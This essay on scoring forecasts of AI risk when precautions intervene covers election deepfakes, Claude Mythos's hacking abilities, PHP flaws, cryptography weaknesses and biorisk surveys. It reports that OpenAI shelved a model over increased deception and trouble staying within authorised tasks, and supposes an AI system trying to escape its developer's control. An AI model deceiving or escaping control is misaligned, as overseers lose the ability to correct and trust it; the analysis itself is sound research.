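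However, this was not a demanding test of skill. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a chance of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. These results favour the experts on the speed of AI progress, but the experts could still be wrong about its danger. There is also a separate dispute about whether probabilities of an AI catastrophe mean anything at all.

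### Errors that every forecaster shares

The Olympiad forecasts show that any method that compares forecasts only with one another can give a good score to an inaccurate forecast. A superforecaster who said 2% in 2022 would have scored very well against her colleagues' median, even though her forecast was far from what happened.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Each forecast can be written as

forecast = truth + shared error + individual error.

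When a judge subtracts one forecast from another, the truth and the shared error both cancel, leaving only the difference between the individual errors. Reciprocal scoring can therefore expose a careless forecaster or one with an unusual view, but not a mistake that both teams made.

Suppose every hydrologist uses a map that omits a dam upstream, so they all put the no-action risk at 60% when it is 10%. Under reciprocal scoring, they all get a perfect score. If one of them knows about the dam and answers 10%, she gets a penalty of 0.25. She might do better in a self-resolving market, because later forecasters would see her forecast and could infer that she knew something they didn't. But if nobody knows about the dam, the market will close at 60% too. A consistency check would not catch the error either, since forecasts of 60% without a levee and 6% with one can be consistent with each other.

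In 1984, the models of the ozone layer all lacked the reactions that occur on clouds. Two panels of atmospheric chemists could have predicted each other's estimates of ozone loss very accurately and still missed the Antarctic hole.

The wording of a question can also push everyone's answers in the same direction. A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to the institute's survey of the general public, in which people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. If the percentage format did raise or lower everyone's answers, reciprocal scoring could not have revealed it, because the people predicting the forecasts were answering in the same format.

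Shared background can have a similar effect. Another commenter quoted the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement worry about human extinction. Agreement among such experts, or among superforecasters who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately.

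Only evidence from outside the group can expose a shared error. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) therefore recommends using scores based on other people's judgements alongside ordinary accuracy scores. In the Covid-19 study, the total number of deaths showed that the forecasters had been too optimistic, although nobody could check their estimates for the 13 policies. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. They include the rise in global temperature, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the number of major health emergencies, but the answers can't settle what will happen by 2100.

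## Judging AI warnings that have already met a response

Some warnings about AI concern the next few months, so a judge can check them soon. But companies and governments usually respond before the predicted harm is due, so the judge has to decide whether their response was large enough to explain what happened. The checks used for Y2K also help, especially looking at people who did little in response and at places where protection failed.

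### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for the time, but released only a small version. It warned in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It gave no probabilities or dates. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

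Withholding the model explains little of this quiet outcome. In August, two computer science graduates released a copy of similar size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and from November anyone could download the original. No flood of fake news followed, though one should have if GPT-2 had been capable of causing it.

A forecast of serious harm from GPT-2 itself would therefore have been wrong. OpenAI had not made such a forecast, and it described the staged release as an experiment. Its list of misuses was a good forecast of what people would do with later models.

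### Deepfakes in elections

The warnings before the 2024 elections were stronger. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI made it easy to produce and about three billion people were due to vote. In January, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in their primary. The next month, American regulators ruled such calls illegal, and 20 technology companies promised to help detect and label deceptive AI content.

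Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 elections, but researchers found little sign that they changed the results. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For the deceptive ones, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

The response was probably too weak to explain why fakes did not disrupt the 2024 elections. The companies' promise did not cover free software that anyone could run at home to clone a voice or fake a picture. People who wanted to mislead voters also had easier methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. The forecast that almost anyone could make a convincing fake was right, but the forecast of disruption should count as wrong despite the precautions.

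Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 US midterms than in 2024. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, put the $187 million at over 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 at most in 2024. Some ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

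A judge should now accept that campaigns use AI fakes widely, about two years later than many people expected. Labels can't have prevented much harm if most of the videos weren't labeled. But these figures don't measure whether an ad changed anyone's vote. To find out, researchers could compare polls in areas where a deepfake ran with polls in similar areas where it didn't.

### Claude Mythos Preview

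Hacking is a better test because investigators can often find out whether an attack succeeded and how. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that, without human help, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers did not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Through Project Glasswing, it limited access to a few major technology companies so that they could repair their software first, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

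A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears were looking exaggerated. It was too soon to tell, because only a few companies had access to the model. Under that restriction, a quiet month is weak evidence against the fears, as the quiet New Year was after the Y2K repairs. A judge who began with even odds that unrestricted access would have caused a wave of severe attacks within a month should stay close to even odds.

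OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5, is a more useful comparison. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and at writing exploits, programs that use those bugs. If attackers could get a similar model much more easily and still caused no wave of attacks, the restriction on Mythos can't be the main reason there wasn't one. If this lowers the chance of a quiet month to 60% assuming the danger was real, the judge's belief that it was real should fall from 50% to about 38%.

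But the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), acknowledged that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But according to jc-aiwiki's summary, the review concluded that Mythos was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and about seven months ahead of the trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

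Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos had made a practical difference in finding flaws. The number of publicly reported flaws rose sharply after Project Glasswing began, but so did spending on the search. A company that spends ten times as much looking for flaws would expect to find more of them even with an older model. Running Mythos and an older model on the same software with the same budget would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending.

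Anthropic was right that Mythos was a large advance, at least in writing exploits. Its warning about damage remains mostly untested. To show that Project Glasswing prevented attacks, Anthropic would need cases where a partner patched a flaw that Mythos had found, and attackers later used that flaw against people who had not installed the patch.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, published a warning about Mythos within days of the announcement and later reconsidered it in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. He put the chance that people had overstated those capabilities at "50/50". Nobody can score that estimate without first agreeing how large an exaggeration would count.

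Later events make it even harder to isolate the effect of the original restriction. Masnick and Gellis write on the blog Techdirt that Anthropic shut off access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, within days of releasing them in June, after the Trump administration imposed export controls. Uren (2026) argued that month in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access no longer worked because models that anyone can download were catching up. If he is right, the restriction could have prevented attacks for only a few months.

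### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of damage

A capability forecast predicts what a model will be able to do in a test. If the test uses a fixed set of targets, patching software in use elsewhere does not change the result, so a judge can score the forecast without considering whether people acted on it.

AISI measures AI models' hacking ability by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Over the five months to April, the eight-month estimate implied growth by a factor of about 1.5, and the 4.7-month estimate a factor of about 2.1. Treated as forecasts,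 both estimates were too low, and no precaution could have caused that error.

Damage depends on more than capability. Roughly,

damage = attempts × share of targets still exposed × chance of success × average loss.

In an invented example, better AI triples an attacker's chance of success against an exposed target, and cheaper AI doubles the number of attempts. Over the same period, repairs cut the share of exposed targets from 30% to 5%. Damage stays the same, because 2 × 3 × (5 ÷ 30) = 1. Someone who looked only at damage would conclude that AI had made no difference to hacking, although the danger to an unrepaired system had risen sixfold. A forecaster who predicts damage should therefore also predict how quickly people will install repairs.

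### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would break into websites before their owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

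Five days later, nobody had reported mass attacks. But attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Like the Sheffield laboratory in the Y2K case, the decoys show what could happen where the repair was missing. The break-ins prove that the flaws were real and that attackers were already using them.

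The evidence doesn't prove that the repairs prevented a disaster. Many website owners take weeks or months to install updates, so many real sites were probably still vulnerable on 26 October. If most of them escaped attack over the following months, attackers were less able or less interested than people had feared. Five days is too short to tell. For now, a judge should accept the warning about the flaws but treat the forecast of mass attacks as unsettled. Prevention is a plausible explanation for the quiet so far.

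She could settle more of it by comparing patched sites with unpatched ones. Suppose attackers used the PHP flaws to break into 4% of unpatched sites and 0.2% of patched ones, including some they had reached before the owner installed the patch. The risk for unpatched sites looks 20 times as high. However, owners who delay updates may also choose weak passwords or ignore alarms, so the patch may not account for the whole difference.

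A judge can allow for this by looking at attacks that the repair could not have stopped. If attackers used stolen passwords to break into 2% of the unpatched sites and 1% of the patched ones, careless owners seem to face about twice the risk anyway. Dividing the twentyfold difference by 2 leaves a tenfold difference that the repair could explain. This assumes that carelessness doubles both kinds of risk, which the judge can't fully verify.

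Decoy servers avoid the problem of careless owners. A researcher could set up a thousand identical servers, patch half of them at random and count the break-ins. This would be a randomised trial of what happens when no one acts, without any victims, which is impossible for an epidemic or the ozone layer. But decoys hold nothing worth stealing, and skilled attackers may recognise them, so the trial would measure how often attackers break in but not how much damage they do.

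Patching can also change the risk for unpatched sites. If attackers lose interest in a flaw once most sites have repaired it, the remaining sites become safer, and comparing patched with unpatched sites would understate the benefit of the repairs. If attackers instead concentrate on the few sites that are left, the comparison would overstate the benefit.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Several groups had predicted a rise in AI-assisted attacks before it happened. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging companies to strengthen their defences. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber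 Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap downloadable models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

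The August letter was therefore right about the number of attacks. Its prediction that they would become more complicated has less support, though an attack can be complicated without being novel. The Five Eyes warning is harder to score, because "the timeline" could refer to the first serious attack or to a general change in hacking. A judge scoring the forecast of more attacks doesn't need to consider prevention, since the number rose despite whatever defenders did. She should still ask whether the NCSC found more AI-assisted attacks partly because it was looking harder for them.

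The NCSC also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, the damage should be concentrated among organisations that neglected such practice. Insurers could test this by comparing claims from customers who had installed recent updates with claims from similar customers who hadn't.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, an expensive model, doesn't affect attackers who download a cheap one. The rise in attacks therefore doesn't show that the restriction failed, but it supports Uren's view that restricting one company's model offers limited protection.

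A newer warning, NCSC's *Cyber chief* from November 2026, predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The deadline makes the forecast much easier to score, but the NCSC would also need to say what counts as an attack. An AI-written email that tries to trick an employee of a water company is very different from a hack that cuts off the water. If failed attempts count, the forecast is almost certain to come true, but that would tell us little about damage. The NCSC should also state whether the forecast assumes that organisations make the security investments it was calling for.

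### A model that nobody outside could use

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

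Nobody can now score a forecast of the harm this release would have caused, just as nobody could score the water engineer's 50% forecast after the council imposed its cap. The public also has no unprepared group to examine, because OpenAI made the same release decision for every country. Its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, is a different model, so its record can't show what harm this one would have caused.

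A partial release leaves more evidence. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release an earlier Astra model broadly but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. These testers can report what the model does in real work, but they are less likely than the public to misuse it.

OpenAI can still test narrower forecasts about GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it. Suppose an employee predicted that the model would exceed its instructions in at least 5% of a fixed set of office tasks. The company could have the model do those tasks in a sealed copy of ordinary software and count the violations. This would show whether she understood the model's behaviour, but not how much harm millions of users would have suffered or whether other safeguards would have caught the mistakes.

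### Rewriting the December cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies are withholding the details and have moved up the switch of their own systems to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

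Others had begun to respond before the statement. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their own switch. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used method of elliptic-curve cryptography (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Britain kept its timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030, but the NCSC's technology chief said that the discovery was new and valid and that the deadlines were not optional (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

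Outsiders still don't know how serious the weaknesses are. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. Nor had they said whether the findings break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays the security expert Bruce Schneier's claim that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people.

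The best published attacks on P-256, for example, should need about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform. Cryptographers would call P-256 broken if an attack needed only 2¹¹⁰ steps, which would make it about 260,000 times faster, but it would still be too slow for anyone to use. A well-funded government could carry out an attack that needed 2⁸⁰ steps.

The joint statement combines reassurance about the present with a call to act quickly, which makes sense if the risk is low now but would grow if people kept using the old methods. But it gives no numbers or dates, so almost any outcome would fit it. The companies could write a scorable version without revealing the attack.

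They could start by recording which algorithms are affected and how many steps the attack needs, then publishing a hash of that document. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which doesn't reveal the contents but lets anyone who later sees the file check that nobody has altered it. The file should include a long string of random characters so that nobody can work out its contents by hashing guesses. Mowshowitz recounts that on 29 November the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of an unpublished Anthropic paper's title without adding random characters, and someone worked out the title by the next morning.

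Next, they should separate capability from damage. A capability forecast might give a 15% chance that independent cryptographers will publish an attack needing fewer than 2⁸⁰ steps on one of the listed algorithms by the end of 2027. Switching to new standards doesn't make the listed algorithms harder to break, so it can't prevent such an attack. But secrecy can delay publication. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI told its researchers to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The forecast should therefore assume that the companies keep their methods secret.

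The damage forecast needs to be conditional on a public decision, like the council's vote on the water cap. A decision by NIST, the US standards agency, is a good choice. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST's October timetable deprecates (officially discourages) elliptic-curve methods and RSA, another common form of encryption, after 2030. Soghoian reports that NIST has since promised a faster timetable. The probabilities below are invented, and the harm is a theft of at least $100 million, or of at least a million people's data, by the end of 2030. A theft counts only if the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA or the NCSC publicly confirms that the thieves used one of the recorded weaknesses.

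| NIST's decision by 31 March 2027 | Chance of this decision | Chance of the harm if NIST makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the 2030 date to the end of 2028 or earlier | 60% | 3% |
| Chooses a later date or makes no change | 40% | 8% |

The overall forecast is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 8% = 5%. The 8% assumes that other official deadlines stay as they were on 5 December. These include the deadlines in a June executive order described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The order gives American agencies until 2030 to protect the secrecy of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace the digital signatures that prove who sent a message, and until 2035 to finish everything else.

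If Anthropic or OpenAI made this forecast, they would learn little about the danger from NIST's decision, because they already know how serious the weaknesses are. An outside forecaster would learn more, because an early date might mean NIST had seen something alarming. To advise NIST on the date, she should therefore give separate forecasts for a mild weakness and a severe one, as the water engineer could for wet and dry springs.

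The companies should also say what evidence would count against them. If the recorded attack needs more than 2¹¹⁰ steps and nobody has improved it by 2030, the case for urgency was weak, regardless of what NIST did. They could also agree not to credit the faster timetable with preventing theft unless most large websites had replaced both their encryption and their signatures by the end of 2028. The NCSC says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, but that figure doesn't show how many signatures have been replaced.

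Some targets will remain unprepared whatever happens. Bitcoin relies on an elliptic curve similar to P-256, and some early owners have lost the keys to their coins, so they can't move them to safer wallets. If the weakness applies to that curve and ordinary thieves learn to use it, they should start stealing coins that have not moved for 15 years. If those coins stay put, that would be evidence that criminals don't have a practical attack.

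The absence of bitcoin thefts would be much weaker evidence about governments. An intelligence service that could read its rivals' messages would not give away the secret by stealing bitcoins. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, and replacing the old encryption methods in 2027 would not protect messages copied in 2026. The damage forecast therefore covers only thefts that officials confirm, and its 3% and 8% are not estimates of the chance that someone secretly exploits the weakness.

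Rushing the switch has its own risks, which the companies could forecast separately. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of Y2K without the years of planning and testing, and warns that it could take important systems offline. A forecaster could predict how many large services will have outages of an hour or more that their owners blame on the switch, giving one number for each decision NIST might make. Companies usually have to explain long outages to their customers, so a judge could count these much more easily than secretly decrypted messages.

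## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe can be judged

Critics argue that nobody can judge a forecast of AI catastrophe. A judge can eventually count thefts that exploit a flaw in cryptography, because they have victims, but nobody would survive to check who had predicted a catastrophe that killed everyone. Such a catastrophe could also happen only once, and until then AI developers would keep changing their models and safeguards. After each year without a catastrophe, people who had predicted one could credit the latest precautions.

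Even a proper scoring rule does not encourage honest forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to penalize a forecaster who had understated the risk. If she gives extinction a probability of q, the only Brier score she can ever receive is q², when humanity survives. Lower Brier scores are better, so she does best by forecasting 0%, whatever she believes.

People would survive a disaster that killed 100,000 and could judge the forecasts of it, but such disasters are rare. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of a year without a disaster is 99.7% if the first expert is right and 98.5% if the second is. A judge who began with even odds would need about 240 such years in a row to become 95% confident in the lower figure. Developers would replace their models and safeguards many times in that period, so the risk would not stay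 constant long enough to measure. A single disaster would be stronger evidence than a single year without one, raising the judge's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 83%.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI, so governments should not base policy on such numbers. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents, but extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened before. AI forecasters also have no theory comparable to the one astronomers use for asteroid impacts large enough to end civilisation. Astronomers have never observed such an impact, but they have seen thousands of small ones, which show how quickly impacts become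 rarer as they get larger, and physics shows roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin farming worldwide.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

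They argue that past accuracy can't settle who is right, because it is hard to tell from ordinary records whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

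That number depends heavily on the choice of questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, luck would affect their scores almost equally, and about 800 independent questions would be enough. A judge can also check one forecaster alone. If the forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none occurs, the forecasts were probably too high, since correct forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time.

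AI systems can answer 800 questions about unlikely events, which few people would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks by a group of leading AI models, including forecasts that assume faster or slower AI progress. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to unusual questions, including conditional ones.

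Narayanan and Kapoor would object that skill at forecasting other events may not extend to extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe her. A test on 800 rare events could reveal a general habit of exaggeration, but it couldn't show that a forecaster understands superintelligent AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied below their essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked whether policies should also be good if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is another forecast that nobody can check.

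Governments have to judge the risk even if they refuse to put a number on it. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The programme is worth funding if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as though the chance is lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply, without relying on statistics, that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a reason to demand strong evidence before banning something, but a much weaker objection to using a rough probability to decide how much to spend on safety research.

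### What published estimates assume about the response

The philosopher Toby Ord published some of the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at about one in six over the next hundred years. He put the chance of one caused by unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at about one in ten. Both figures allow for his expectation that people would take the risks more seriously as the risks grew. Ord wrote that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

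To work out the no-action risk from an overall estimate of catastrophe, a reader also needs the chance of a good response and the chance of catastrophe if that response happens. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe overall, an 80% chance that governments and companies respond well, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her estimate of the risk after a poor response must then be 30%, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If she thought a good response only 50% likely, the same 10% would imply 15%. Two people who give figures of 10% and 30% may therefore hold the same view, with one estimating the overall risk and the other the risk after a poor response.

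Other published forecasts also differ in the event and date they cover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of extinction in the next few decades, a forecast it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with an expert panel's forecast of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The 25% comes from an Axios report about Amodei's "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI disaster, which doesn't always mean extinction. Readers also interpret such numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

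Forecasters could avoid some of this confusion by stating what would happen if nobody acted, but "nobody acts" is hard to define for AI, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained. An astronomer can leave people out of an asteroid forecast because the asteroid is on its way whether or not anyone tries to deflect it, but an AI forecast has to include the people who build AI. Customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores instructions, so companies make their systems controllable, and a forecaster therefore can't assume powerful AI with no work on safety. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless.

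That conclusion is too strong. The reader contrasted AI with climate change, but the dispute over RCP8.5 shows that business as usual isn't easy to separate from mitigation there either. Companies build solar farms for the same reason they train obedient AI, to make money. A forecaster in either field can avoid the problem by using the "current policy continued" baseline from the water example. An AI forecaster might assume that companies keep following the safety policies they had published by 1 January 2027 and that no government adds new rules.

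This baseline works better for criminal misuse of a model than for disobedience by the model itself. The measures that protect against misuse, such as filters that block requests about weapons, are mostly separate from the product, so a forecaster can imagine the same model without them. But the training that makes a model less likely to disobey people is largely the training that makes it useful. Without that training, companies would have an unsafe model that hardly anyone used, so the risk might be lower than with a moderately obedient model that runs power stations.

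### The 2025 study of biological risk

The most detailed attempt at conditional forecasts of an AI disaster concerns epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

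Each participant estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated that chance under 13 scenarios about what AI language models could do by early 2026, and under some combinations of AI ability and safeguards. The table shows the experts' median answers to four of these questions.

| Condition | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 | Can events test it? |
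|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | Yes, but one year is very weak evidence |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | Yes, since AI has met the condition, but again only weakly |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | Only if AI reaches that level |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard in place | 0.4% | Only if AI reaches that level and governments and companies adopt the safeguards |

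Under the safeguards in the last row, leading AI companies would have to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests. Companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order would also have to screen their customers and orders.

The 0.4% risk with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25% risk, because both figures assume that AI has helped half of non-experts to make influenza. The study's abstract lists 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% in that order, so a reader could easily think that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. The 1.25% may also understate the risk with no new protection, because the experts may have expected companies to add some anyway.

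One of the study's forecasts can already be judged. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Safeguards could not have caused this error, because the forecast was about a test score.

Once AI had met the condition, experts who stood by their earlier answers should have raised their forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%. A later survey suggests that forecasts did not rise. Several months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage.

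The two panels included different people, so individual experts may not have contradicted themselves. Some may not have heard about o3, or may have decided the virology test mattered less once AI had passed it. Either way, a government that plans to act once a conditional forecast's condition is met should first ask the experts again.

Even if an epidemic occurs in 2028, judges may disagree about its cause. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked whether human bioengineering will cause a major biological event before 2030. Under its rules, the answer depends on whether reputable sources think a human cause is highly likely, since scientific findings may not be conclusive. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, so judges might wait years to score a forecast even after an obvious disaster.

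### Breaking a catastrophe into links

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Kapoor co-wrote, argues that assessing whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound account of how it could do so and a robust way to test that account. Its review found that existing studies were often speculative or used weak methods. One way to provide both is to break the forecast into causal steps and test as many as possible.

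*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk using six quantities, from the number of potential attackers and their intentions to the number of deaths. Its estimate of the annual risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gains certain abilities. These figures resemble the survey's, but the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a survey for this paper, so the two sets of estimates aren't fully independent.

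In an invented example of such a breakdown, an optimist and a pessimist forecast whether an AI system acting against its instructions will kill at least a million people by the end of 2035. Each probability in the table assumes that the links above it have happened.

| Link | Optimist | Pessimist | How a judge could test it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: an AI system can run a month-long hacking operation without help | 50% | 80% | Tests in a sealed network |
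| Dangerous behaviour: such a system tries to escape its developer's control | 20% | 50% | Tests and incident reports |
| Access: it can reach systems that control essential services | 50% | 75% | Audits of where companies use it |
| Failure of safeguards: nobody stops it in time | 10% | 50% | Drills, though only partly |
| Damage: at least a million people die | 1% | 40% | None |

Multiplying the links gives 0.005% for the optimist and 6% for the pessimist, a 1,200-fold difference. If the first three links have come true by 2029, the optimist's forecast rises to 0.1% and the pessimist's to 20%. The pessimist has the better Brier score on all three links, but the two forecasts for what remains still differ by a factor of 200.

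Suppose both then conclude from repeated drills that safeguards would fail 20% of the time. The optimist's forecast becomes 0.2% and the pessimist's 8%. The pessimist's forecast is still 40 times the optimist's, entirely because they disagree about the damage link, which nobody has tested. Evidence now exists for four of the five links, but it does not settle whether the danger is small or large.

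A judge who trusts both forecasters equally would average 0.2% and 8% to get 4.1%, which neither forecaster believes. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. The average is still useful to a government deciding how much to spend, because it has to allow for the pessimist being right. But the government should publish both forecasts beside the average to show that the forecasters disagree about damage.

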